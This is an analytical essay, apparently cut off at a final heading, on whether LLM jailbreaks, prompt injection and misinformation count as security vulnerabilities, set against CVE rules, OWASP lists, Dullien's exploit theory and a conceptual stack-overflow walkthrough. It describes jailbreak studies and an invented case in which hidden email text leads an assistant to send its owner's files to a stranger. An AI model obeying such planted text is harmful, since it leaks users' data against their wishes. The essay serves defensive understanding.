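# Are Jailbreaks and Misinformation Security Vulnerabilities? Language Model Failures Compared with Conventional Cybersecurity

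## Language models and the failures in dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do a growing number of software assistants. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, and users mostly expect true answers. But users can sometimes talk a model into giving an answer its developer has forbidden, and models sometimes state falsehoods. The dispute is over whether either of these is a security failure.

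Part of the disagreement is over what "vulnerability" means. The CVE Program, the international programme that assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, uses the term for a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to violate its security policy. A security policy is the set of stated or implied rules on who may do what with a system and its data. Much of what goes wrong with language models fits this definition awkwardly, because often the code has no defect and nobody has opened a file they weren't allowed to open.

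Security catalogues call these failures vulnerabilities anyway. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes false output as "a core vulnerability for applications relying on these models". The lists have no legal force, but the choice of word has some practical importance because auditors and corporate buyers treat the lists as a baseline, according to Respan, a company that sells testing tools for AI software.

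### How a model reads a prompt and answers it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, commonly a word or part of one. The company that builds a chatbot usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. These might set a tone or list subjects to avoid. The model also receives the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any text the application fetches, such as web pages or emails. Respan explains that all of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, with no enforced trust boundary between the pieces.

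Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over a fetched document, but this doesn't enforce a separation between them. The model learns the priority as a tendency, much as it learns grammar, and the tendency has exceptions. A language model has no equivalent of the mechanism database software can use to keep commands separate from values, so a sentence in a web page can affect its output just as an instruction would.

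A language model produces its answer one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the new token added. The pick normally involves some chance, called sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how much. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers, one of them a refusal, even though the software has not changed. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set the temperature to zero to reduce this noise in *Jailbroken*, an early study of why safeguards on models fail. They then repeated the tests at a temperature of one and found that their best attacks still worked.

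Refusals come from safety training and from classifiers. Safety training follows pretraining, in which a model learns language from a very large body of text. The developer trains the model further on judgements by people or by other models, until a refusal becomes the likely reply to certain kinds of request. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as breaking the content policy, the developer's rules on what the model may say or help with. It can block an answer that the main model would have given. It has to interpret a text's meaning and purpose, so it also makes errors, blocking some texts that follow the policy and passing some that break it.

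Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training leaves gaps. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a request can make these aims conflict. Pretraining is also much broader than safety training, so a model can understand and answer some kinds of request that it was never trained to refuse. The researchers based attacks on these two ideas and tested them on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing and 317 more that they generated themselves. The attacks succeeded on all 32, and on over 96% of the whole collection.

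Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how a current one would do. Wei and colleagues' diagnosis is of more lasting interest. They argued that such failures may be inherent to the training methods of the time, and that larger models would not fix them. Some practitioners now plan on that basis. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition of its list for language models (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that security has to assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do.

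### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misinformation

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce what its content policy forbids. In Wei and colleagues' more exact definition, a jailbreak attack takes a request P for something the model was trained to avoid and submits a modified request P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P.

This definition depends on the developer's choices. The same answer would be ordinary output from a model that had not been trained against P. The definition also sets no standard for the answer's quality. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply was on topic, without grading its accuracy, though they remark that the replies often appeared informative. A jailbreak that succeeds by this measure might yield something dangerous or something useless.

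Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that a model follows as if a more trusted party had written it. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text, for instance to override the application developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside an email, document or web page, and the user may never notice it. According to Respan's guide, which paraphrases OWASP's 2026 entry, the text need not be visible on screen or readable by a human, and an image or sound recording can carry it.

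Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and writers separate them in different ways. In *jailbreak*, an entry in a glossary for programmers, Pozo Ramos distinguishes them by target. A jailbreak targets the model's own restrictions on output, while a prompt injection exploits the way untrusted text is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Text planted in a web page can do both at once. For a defender, one practical difference is that the adversary in a jailbreak is the person prompting the model, whereas in an indirect injection it is someone else, and the person prompting the model may well be the victim.

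Catalogues do not agree on the filing:

- OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The history may explain this. SC Media, a security news outlet, recounts that in 2023 OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, and that by 2025 it had widened the description and drawn a clearer line between direct and indirect injection.
- IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them "two distinct techniques", while accepting that either can help the other along.
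- NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The OECD summary of it lists direct and indirect prompt injection, with "misuse violations" as a separate item. Cisco explains that a misuse violation means getting output that could harm other people, and that an attacker might use direct prompting to get it.

NIST classifies a jailbreak by its technique (direct prompting) and its goal (misuse). Its taxonomy also includes goals that come directly from older security practice: making a system unusable, corrupting what it does, or extracting private data.

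OWASP's grouping is useful to a developer hardening an application, since in both cases an input changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways. It is less useful for deciding whether security has failed, because it puts a customer who coaxes a chatbot into writing something offensive under the same heading as a stranger who empties somebody's mailbox.

Misinformation here means false or misleading model output presented as true, whether or not anyone intended it. OWASP names hallucination as a major cause. A model hallucinates when it fills gaps in its training data with statistically likely text that reads well but is made up. Biased or incomplete training data can also produce false output.

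OWASP's 2023 list had an entry called "Overreliance", which, as Respan notes, focused on the user's behaviour. The 2025 list renamed it "Misinformation" and shifted the focus to the output. The August 2026 edition brought reliance back into the definition. As reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it defines misinformation as output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading and that appears credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an AI agent's action. This seems to exclude a false statement that nobody would believe or act on.

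The same edition moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh. According to Respan, OWASP had previously ranked by a vote of practitioners alone. This time it also collected 7,714 real incidents, sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave that record a quarter of the weight. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection came first overall, but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count alone can't rule out the simpler explanation that successful attacks were still uncommon.

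The high count for misinformation is decent evidence that false output often does damage, but it is weak evidence that the damage is a security matter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harms involving AI, which presumably records a harm whether or not anyone would call it a security failure. The choice of databases therefore partly determined the answer before any incidents were counted.

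### Five test cases

These definitions are broad enough to leave plenty of room for argument, so it helps to have a fixed set of concrete cases. The five below are invented and simplified. Overflow and Open storage come from conventional computing, and the other three involve language models.

1. **Overflow.** A server program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for whatever a visitor sends, and never checks the length. An attacker sends an input that is too long. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites values that determine what the processor runs next, and the attacker's own instructions take over the server. The programmers made a mistake: a correct program would have checked the length.

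2. **Open storage.** A company keeps customer records with a cloud storage provider. An employee leaves the folder on a setting that makes it publicly readable. The provider's software is correctly written and does what the setting tells it to do. A stranger comes across the address and downloads the records, without guessing a password or deceiving anyone.

3. **Jailbreak.** A user with an ordinary account asks a chatbot for working attack code, which the content policy forbids, and the chatbot refuses. The user keeps trying and eventually persuades it to write the code. The chatbot has no access to other people's files, and the user sees nobody else's data. The servers run normally throughout. What the user has at the end is a piece of text, and harm to a third party would require someone to go and use it.

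4. **Email.** An assistant has its owner's permission to read mail, open files and send messages. A stranger sends the owner an email containing text that does not show on the screen. The owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction and sends the owner's files to the stranger, who never had permission to see them. The way the owner or the supplier set up the assistant may be part of the story. Respan, explaining what OWASP calls excessive agency, gives the example of an extension that needs only to read a mailbox but can also send from it.

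5. **Wrong dose.** A parent asks a model, in good faith, how much of a common medicine to give a child. The model replies fluently with a figure ten times too high. Nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the question. OWASP includes a similar scenario in its 2025 entry, in which a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough, patients come to harm, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP adds that this breakdown did not require a malicious attacker.

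The obvious tests sort these cases differently. A test for programming mistakes in the code includes Overflow but excludes Open storage, where the software worked as written. A test for private data reaching someone with no right to it includes both Email and Open storage, although Email involves a language model and Open storage a single wrong setting. A test that requires a hostile person excludes Wrong dose. It is less clear whether that test excludes Jailbreak, since the user might be a criminal, a security researcher or someone merely curious, and the chatbot's output could be identical for all of them.

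## What counts as a vulnerability: exploited defects and configuration errors

The CVE Program leaves most decisions about what counts as a vulnerability to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that it authorises to assign identifiers. Many CNAs are suppliers judging reports about their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run reward schemes for people who report bugs. CNAs have different interests and deal with different kinds of software, so the programme gives them a common definition and rules for applying it.

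Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Its definition of a vulnerability is the same as in version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024, but some of the surrounding rules and the numbering have changed since then. For instance, rule 4.1.4 used to cover insecure default settings and now covers physical attacks. The rule numbers below are from version 4.2.0.

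### The CVE definition, clause by clause

The definition has two parts. Under the first, a vulnerability is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the second, it is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

The term "weakness" covers more than programming errors. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA may also recognise a new vulnerability in code that nobody has changed. The rules give the examples of some old encryption methods, which faster computers can now break, and protocols that send data unencrypted, which people have become less willing to accept. These programs work as they did when they were released, but attackers can now do more or users can reasonably expect more.

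"Product" ties the weakness to something a supplier provides, including services that run only on the supplier's own computers. A CNA should not assign an identifier to a vulnerability in a product that was never publicly available. A company's internal payroll program could therefore contain exactly the bug in Overflow and never get a CVE entry. The rule limits the catalogue to vulnerabilities worth listing, and being left out does not make the payroll program any safer.

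A vulnerability differs from an ordinary bug in that someone can exploit it to harm at least one of the three security properties. An overflow threatens all three, since an attacker who controls the server can read its data, alter it or shut the machine down. Rule 4.1.2 has the same requirement, in that a CNA should not count conditions or behaviours with no security impact as vulnerabilities. The rule's examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, or "another violation of security policy". The last example is open-ended and makes the test of impact depend on the second half of the definition.

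What counts as a vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the policy. Some policies are explicit, such as a list of the people who may open a file. Others are implicit. The owner of the server in Overflow has probably never written down that visitors may not run their own instructions on it, but the rule still applies. A supplier can also create a policy by making a promise. The rules generally exclude physical attacks, so a thief who removes a disk and reads it has not revealed a vulnerability in the computer. But if a product has a feature that deletes the user's data after several failed logins, and someone finds a way round it, a CNA should recognise a vulnerability, because the supplier undertook to defend against that kind of physical attack.

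The second half of the definition may restate the first or add to it. If it restates the first, breaking a policy matters only where someone has leaked data, altered data or disrupted the system. If it adds to the first, breaking any security policy is enough. Overflow and Open storage count as vulnerabilities on either reading. Jailbreak might not, because the user gets round the developer's rule without harming the data or the service. Even on the second reading, that rule has to be a *security* policy, and the definition does not specify what makes a rule a security policy.

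The CVE Program's rules leave some matters to a CNA's judgement, including violations of a policy or claim. A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A CVE identifier is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that somebody with relevant experience judged a problem to be a vulnerability.

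Other definitions are broader. Shirey's (2007) *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, an informational document and not a standard, gives one for the internet engineering community. InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability*, an entry in a terminology database for archivists, reproduces it: a "flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management" that someone could exploit to violate the system's security policy. The CVE definition also refers to a security policy, but it covers products, while Shirey's covers systems and includes how people operate and manage them. Under Shirey's definition, a badly run system can therefore have a vulnerability even if the products in it were carefully built.

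NIST's glossary collects several definitions, most of which are similarly broad. They include security procedures and internal controls, which an organisation may carry out without a computer. One version, like Shirey's, ends with a violation of the system security policy. Others mention no policy and refer only to a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or, in some versions, trigger.

Even under these shorter versions, which don't mention a policy, a vulnerability probably still requires one. A customer who downloads a file from a shop's website and a thief who downloads the shop's customer list may send the server very similar requests. We call the thief's request an exploit because the thief was not supposed to get the list. Without some rule about who may do what, even an implicit one, it is hard to see how anyone could tell exploiting a system from using it.

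### Permitted and forbidden states

In computer security, a state is a complete description of a system at one moment, including the contents of its memory and files and the permissions of everyone connected to it. A security policy divides the possible states into permitted and forbidden ones. Each input moves the system from one state to another.

Suppose a security policy permits some of a system's states and forbids the others. The system starts in a permitted state s₀, and an attacker can send it inputs from a set A. The system has a vulnerability, relative to that policy and that attacker, if some sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from A takes it from s₀ to a forbidden state. The sequence is the exploit, and the vulnerability is whatever feature of the system makes it work.

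This description includes a policy and an attacker but no defect. Changing either the policy or the attacker can change whether a program is vulnerable, even if the program stays the same. A web server that sends a file to anyone who asks is working properly if the file is a restaurant's menu, but has a serious problem if it is the restaurant's payroll. Likewise, an input that only the administrator can send gives a stranger no way in.

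This picture is simplified, because a single state does not always show whether someone has broken the policy. A screen displaying a secret looks the same whether its owner or a thief typed the password. A thief might also guess a password on the first try, which no designer can prevent. A usable policy therefore often has to cover whole sequences of events, and sometimes their probability.

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, allowed for this in a theory of exploitation that he published in 2017. His example, in Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made of a password and a secret. On receiving the right password the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of them. The informal policy is that nobody should get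 a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien turned this into a game in which a defender stores a randomly chosen password and secret, and an attacker interacts with the server before and after. If the attacker sends n inputs in total, the policy is:

probability that the attacker obtains the secret ≤ n / 2³²

An attacker who beats this bound is doing better than guessing and has therefore violated the policy, but getting the secret through a lucky guess is not a violation.

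### From an overlong input to control of the server

An overflow shows how a programming mistake can let an input put a program into a forbidden state. The details vary by processor and program, but the textbook version works as follows.

A program consists largely of functions, blocks of code that each perform one task. When one function calls another, the computer saves a return address, the place in the program where it should resume when the called function finishes. Many systems save this address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the called function's temporary data. Suppose a function on the server reserves 64 bytes on the stack for a visitor's text. The next 8 bytes hold some other saved value, and the 8 after that hold the return address.

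1. The attacker sends 80 bytes. The function copies them into memory in order, beginning at the start of the reserved space, and never checks how many there are.
2. The first 64 bytes fill the reserved space. The next 8 overwrite the saved value, and the last 8 overwrite the return address.
3. The function finishes. The processor fetches the return address and continues from wherever it points. Nothing in memory marks this number as a visitor's text.
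4. In the classic attack, the first 64 bytes contain machine instructions, and the false return address points to them. The processor runs them with all the permissions of the server program.

The visitor had permission to supply text but has supplied instructions that the computer runs. The repair is easy to specify, because the function only needs to refuse any byte after the sixty-fourth. A developer can make that change, test it and send it to everyone who runs the software.

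Modern systems make this attack harder. One defense places a secret value in front of the return address and checks it before the function returns. Others mark the stack as data that the processor must not execute, or load programs at unpredictable addresses. Attackers have adapted, for instance by pointing the return address at fragments of code already in the program. Dullien describes a historical pattern in which researchers publish a mitigation and others then publish ways to bypass it. He attributes this to many mitigations blocking only one method of exploitation.

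### Exploitation as programming an unintended machine

Dullien argues that we can't say what a flaw in a program is without some idea of what a flawless version would have done. He calls that version the intended machine. It has a definite set of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. A developer writes a program to imitate the intended machine on a general-purpose processor, which can be in vastly more states than the design needs.

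Dullien then sorts the processor's states into sane, transitory and weird. A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs only in the middle of a normal step and always leads to the step's proper end. All other states are weird and have no counterpart in the design. An overflow produces a weird state, since the intended server never uses a visitor's text as a return address.

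Once the processor is in a weird state, the program's ordinary code may keep running, but on data its author never planned for. Each further input changes that data, much as an instruction would. The attacker has a new, awkward computer to program, which Dullien calls a weird machine. He defines exploitation as choosing a suitable starting point, getting the program into a weird state, and programming the weird machine until it violates a security property of the intended machine.

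Dullien demonstrates this on two versions of his password server. He assumes an attacker who can stop the server at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, except in the cells that represent the processor's registers. One version stores its pairs of passwords and secrets in a simple row of memory cells. The other uses a linked list, where each entry takes up three cells that hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry.

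The linked list is exploitable. The attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs so that the defender's entry sits directly after one of the attacker's own in memory. The attacker then flips a bit that increases a stored address by one. When the server follows this address, it reads the attacker's entry one cell off and treats the attacker's secret as a password. The attacker sends that secret, and the server accepts it and frees three cells, the third of which holds the defender's password. Freeing the cells overwrites that password with an address, which is 12 in Dullien's example. The attacker then sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

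The server executes only its own instructions, with no new code from the attacker, and the policy still fails. Overwriting a return address is a convenient way to get control, but an exploit doesn't require this kind of control.

The simple row of cells withstands the same attacker. Some bit flips put that version into weird states too, but Dullien proves that they give no significant advantage. An attacker who couldn't flip bits could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra inputs, which is few compared with the 4.3 billion possible passwords. So even in software that handles secrets, a malfunction is not necessarily a vulnerability, because the program can behave in a way its design never provided for without violating its security policy.

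Proofs of this kind are rare, and expert opinion is a poor substitute. Dullien recalls bugs in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random hardware faults, that much of the security community was convinced attackers could make no meaningful use of. Attackers or researchers later did. One working exploit is enough to confirm that a flaw "can be exploited", as the CVE definition requires, but ruling this out means considering everything an attacker might try.

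Dullien's account of exploits is hard to apply to jailbreaks, where the prompt would be a program for an unintended machine. He regards *every* input as a form of programming, including the inputs of ordinary users, and an exploit differs because it goes through states outside the design. A language model has no such design. Its developer chose the training method and the examples, and training then produced billions of numbers that nobody specified individually. The software multiplies and adds those numbers correctly whether the model refuses or writes working attack code. To sort the model's states into sane and weird ones, someone would first have to write down what the intended model does with every prompt.

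### Configuration errors

Open storage doesn't fit Dullien's account either. Many customers have good reasons to make a folder public, and the provider's software never enters a weird state when it applies that setting. Yet the company's policy forbids strangers from having its customer records, and a stranger can get them with an ordinary file request.

Whether the CVE Program's rules treat a configuration error as a vulnerability depends largely on who chose the setting and what users could have known about it.

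| Setting | What a CNA should decide under rule 4.1.3 |
|---|---|
| A default that is poorly documented, or that leads to surprising security behaviour | It is a vulnerability |
| A default that an attacker can exploit directly | It is a vulnerability |
| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | The CNA may decide that it is not a vulnerability |
| A change from the default, well documented or commonly understood, that an authorised user made | It is not a vulnerability |

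The categories overlap, since a default might be both widely known and directly exploitable. According to the rules, decisions about defaults are likely to need judgement and cause disputes.

The emphasis on surprise is new. Version 4.0 had only one sentence on the subject, which stated that insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations*, a discussion on the programme's public code repository, zmanion objected that "insecure" is subjective and changes meaning over time, and that suppliers might make worse design choices just to avoid getting a CVE identifier. The proposal was to ask whether the default would surprise people, and to exclude open defaults that suppliers had documented well and consistently. The programme adopted most of this in version 4.2.0 but softened the exclusion, so a CNA *may* leave out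 a well-documented default but has no general instruction to do so.

If the test for a vulnerability is whether a default surprises users, a supplier can make the default less likely to qualify by documenting it better, without changing the software. This makes sense if a vulnerability is a gap between what a system permits and what its users reasonably think it permits, since good documentation narrows that gap. The test is less satisfying if few customers read the documentation.

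The open storage example doesn't specify who made the folder public. The stranger gets the same records either way, but whether the product has a vulnerability depends on this detail. Suppose the provider makes every new folder public and mentions this only in an obscure manual, and the employee didn't notice. A CNA should then find a vulnerability in the provider's product, even though all of its code works as written. If new folders instead start out private, and the employee made this one public after clicking through a clear warning, the product has no vulnerability under rule 4.1.3.5.

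In the second version, the company still has a security problem. Shirey's definition covers it because operation and management are part of the system, and NIST's covers it through its reference to procedures and internal controls. The vulnerability is best described as being in the company's system rather than the provider's product. This description also makes clear that the company has to act, by changing a setting, and that the provider has nothing to repair.

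CISA, the United States government's cybersecurity agency, has given federal agencies similar advice. According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA said in August 2026 that the CVE Program does not provide a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities. CISA's examples of omissions include exploitable configurations of login and identity systems, and problems that often come from the unique configuration of one web service. CISA wants agencies to fix these web problems even when they have no CVE identifier. A missing identifier is therefore weak evidence that a problem is not a vulnerability, particularly when the problem exists at only one organisation.

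Many permission problems do get recorded as vulnerabilities. CIRCL's *Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 2,159 vulnerabilities in which a product's permissions let unintended people read or modify something critical. In one from August 2026, a program called RansomLook did not restrict who could read the file containing the secret key that protects login sessions, so other users of the same computer could forge an administrator's session. CIRCL lists another 551 vulnerabilities for a related class, insecure default settings. Some of these entries presumably also involve careless code, since a developer could have written a line to set stricter permissions. But the records show that unsafe settings are an established kind of vulnerability.

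### The Vertex AI dispute

People can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. One example, from January 2026, involves Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI software. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described two ways for a user with few permissions to acquire many more. Both researchers work at XM Cyber, which sells tools for finding such weaknesses.

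Both methods use service agents, which are accounts Google creates so its services can act on a customer's behalf. A service agent often has broad permissions across a project. Anyone who gets its access token, a temporary credential, can use those permissions.

The first method uses Ray on Vertex AI, a feature that spreads work across a cluster of computers. A customer can give an employee the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which is supposed to be read-only. Shparaga and Hasson found that a person with this role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to an interactive shell, a window for typing commands. The shell ran with root privileges, which gave the viewer full control over that computer. The viewer could then request the service agent's token and use it to read and write data in the customer's storage and databases.

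The second method targets Agent Engine, which runs AI agents that developers have uploaded. An attacker with permission to update an agent could add a tool containing hostile code. When a query caused the agent to use the tool, the code ran and gave the attacker access to the underlying computer, and from there to another service agent's token. With that token, the attacker could read all chat sessions, the language model's stored memories and files in the customer's storage.

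The researchers called both problems vulnerabilities. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it also passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

Neither method depends on a model misunderstanding anything, since the first involves no prompt and the hostile part of the second is ordinary program code. The dispute is about policy, specifically what the Viewer role is supposed to allow. If the role is meant to give read-only access, then a link to a root shell violates the policy. If the role is only a name for a list of permissions, and that list happens to include the shell, then the viewer did only what was permitted.

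Shparaga and Hasson quote Google's verdict without any detailed argument for it, so we can only guess at its reasons. Google's position seems stronger for Agent Engine. Anyone allowed to replace an agent's code can expect to control what the agent does, and customers should grant that permission carefully. The researchers answer that the attacker gains privileges that the update did not require, which is a fair point but perhaps shows poor design rather than a vulnerability. Google's position looks much weaker for Ray. Few administrators would expect a read-only role to come with root access, and the researchers themselves were surprised. Under the test that the CVE Program adopted seven months later, that surprise would count heavily towards calling it a vulnerability.

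Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found related problems on the same platform, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how the researchers deployed a malicious agent and extracted its service agent's credentials. The default permissions allowed them to read everything in the customer's storage buckets for that project. The credentials also gave access to Google's private repositories, which an ordinary user's account could not reach. That access is harder to describe as intended, since Google had evidently meant to keep customers out.

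Google responded by documenting more explicitly how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions it needs. By the time Unit 42 published, Google had also changed the process for deploying agents. These changes show that a supplier can take a report seriously and act on it without admitting that there was a vulnerability, even while that question is unsettled.

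### Model failures that resemble configuration errors

Some failures of language model applications are ordinary configuration errors. For example, an email assistant may have permission to send messages when its owner only wanted summaries. If an administrator removed that permission, hidden text in an email could still distort the summary but could no longer make the assistant send files, because the mail system would block the message whatever text the model produced. The administrator can check the setting in advance by reading the list of permissions and trying to send a message.

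A classifier's threshold looks like another setting. Many classifiers score each request, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the content policy, and the software blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 break the policy. A threshold of 0.9 might block 600 of these along with 1,000 harmless requests, while lowering it to 0.5 might block 950 of them along with 30,000 harmless ones. Any imperfect classifier involves this kind of trade-off.

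An engineer could misconfigure the threshold by setting it to 1 for a test and forgetting to change it back. The classifier would then block nothing. This would be the same sort of mistake as leaving a private folder public, and the engineer could correct it by restoring the value that the developer had chosen. But that value is a compromise. At 0.9 the service lets through 400 forbidden requests a day, and at 0.5 it turns away 30,000 people who did nothing wrong. No threshold blocks every forbidden request and still allows every legitimate one, whereas in Open storage one setting keeps out every stranger and still admits the employees who need the records.

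Conventional security has imperfect settings too. The manufacturer of a fingerprint reader has to choose how closely a finger must match the stored pattern. If the requirement is too loose, the reader admits strangers, and if it is too strict, it locks out the owner. Fingerprint readers still count as security devices, so the lack of a perfect setting is not enough to disqualify a classifier. However, the rule behind a fingerprint reader is definite. The finger either belongs to the phone's owner or it doesn't, and a stranger who gets in has clearly violated the policy. With a content policy, two careful people may disagree about whether a request breaks it, so there can be doubt about the rule as well as the device. The CVE Program also has a separate rule on getting past imperfect detection, which makes the label "vulnerability" even harder to apply here.

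The comparison with configuration errors is weakest for the model itself. A developer can add a sentence to the system prompt that forbids attack code, and the model will probably refuse more often, but this doesn't remove an ability the way revoking a permission does. There is also no setting that makes answers true. In Wrong dose, an administrator checking the settings beforehand could not have found one that would produce a figure ten times too high.

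A model failure can be a security matter even if the code has no defect. Open storage has no code defect either, but it still involves a vulnerability under the wider definitions, or under the CVE Program's own rules if the public setting was a surprising default. A vulnerability does need a security policy and a way for someone to violate it. Email has both, because the owner never gave the stranger permission to see the files. In Jailbreak, the user had permission to use the chatbot and saw nobody else's data, so the only policy the user could have violated is the developer's rule about what the chatbot may write.

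## Safety and security: whether a hostile actor makes the difference

Many people would settle these cases by asking who caused the harm. In the usual distinction, safety concerns harm from accidents and failures, while security concerns harm from adversaries, meaning people who want to cause the harm or profit from it. A cracked wing on an aircraft is a safety problem, while a hijacker on board is a security problem. By this distinction, Wrong dose would be a safety failure because the parent asked in good faith, and Email would be a security failure because a stranger planted the hidden text.

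One advantage of this test is that it doesn't require deciding whether the code is defective, which is hard with a language model. But the test is less reliable than it looks, even for conventional software.

### Two accounts of the distinction

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security partly by what each protects. Safety work is meant to prevent a system from harming the world around it, for instance when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian or a model gives misleading information. Security work is meant to protect the system itself, including its training data and secrets, from malicious outsiders.

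The disciplines also tend to address different threats. Safety work mostly deals with accidents, which happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate those rates from past data and try to lower the average. Security work deals with an adversary who looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence goes up. Qi and colleagues describe these as two different optimisation problems. Let L(θ, x) be the harm when a system with settings θ receives input x. Let D be the mix of inputs in ordinary use, and A the set of inputs an attacker can send.

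Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over inputs x drawn from D.

Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over inputs x in A.

A hostile actor can make a large difference. Suppose one question in a million draws a dangerous answer from a model, and the model receives five million questions a day. Ordinary use would then produce about five dangerous answers a day, and halving that rate would be useful. But an attacker who knows which question to send can get a dangerous answer whenever they like. Halving the rate won't stop this attacker unless the developer happens to fix that question.

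Qi and colleagues use this point to defend safety training against the claim that it doesn't work. Jailbreaks show that it fails against people trying to defeat it, but it can still reduce accidental harm to everyone else. Wei and colleagues' high success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user would have got from the same models.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security mainly by intention. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as a system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", which preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability. In their view, a security problem involves an asset worth protecting, an intentional adversary, and a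 vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. To detect deliberate changes like hers, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that only she and Bob have.

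The two papers agree on most examples. Both put a chatbot's false answers under safety, and jailbreaks and prompt injection under security. Cases are harder to classify when judging by what is harmed gives a different answer from judging by whether there is an adversary.

| | Nobody intends harm | Somebody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system or its data suffer** | A failing disk destroys customer records | Overflow, Email |
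| **People outside the system suffer** | Wrong dose | A user gets attack code from a chatbot and uses it on a stranger |

Lin and colleagues would presumably treat the failing disk as a safety matter, since nobody intended it to fail. But the failure makes data unavailable, and protecting availability is part of a security specialist's job. They would treat the attack code as a security matter, because the user misused the chatbot deliberately.

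Qi and colleagues would probably divide the attack code case in two. Getting round the chatbot's safeguards would be a security failure, and the later harm to the stranger would fall under safety. This division only works if the safeguards are part of the system that security protects. They argue that the safeguards are, and that breaking them is a security failure even if the resulting text is impractical. But anyone who doubts that jailbreaks are security failures would probably deny that the safeguards are part of that system.

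### Whether there has to be an adversary

In Open storage, the company has a vulnerability from the moment the employee leaves the folder public, even if no stranger ever finds the address. An auditor who noticed the setting would report it before any theft occurred. The stranger doesn't have to be hostile, either. If someone downloaded the records out of curiosity or by mistake, the customers would still have lost their privacy.

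Security specialists therefore care about *possible* adversaries. The CVE Program's definition requires only that someone can exploit the weakness. Lin and colleagues' account can be read the same way, since they describe a vulnerability as something an adversary "can leverage". The NIST definitions that mention triggering a weakness seem to cover accidents too.

However, almost any failure has an imaginable adversary, and the adversary matters only if they could cause the failure. Qi and colleagues describe how an attacker can make a one-in-a-million accident certain by "controlling the route" to the failure. In Open storage, any stranger has this control, because an ordinary file request is enough. In Wrong dose, somebody might want the parent to get the wrong figure, but they have no means of causing it, because the parent types the question and nobody has tampered with the model. This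 would change if the model had taken its figure from a web page that person had edited.

A failure is a vulnerability only if a possible adversary has some means of causing it. An engineer can investigate whether such a means exists without knowing anyone's motives.

### Whether an adversary is enough

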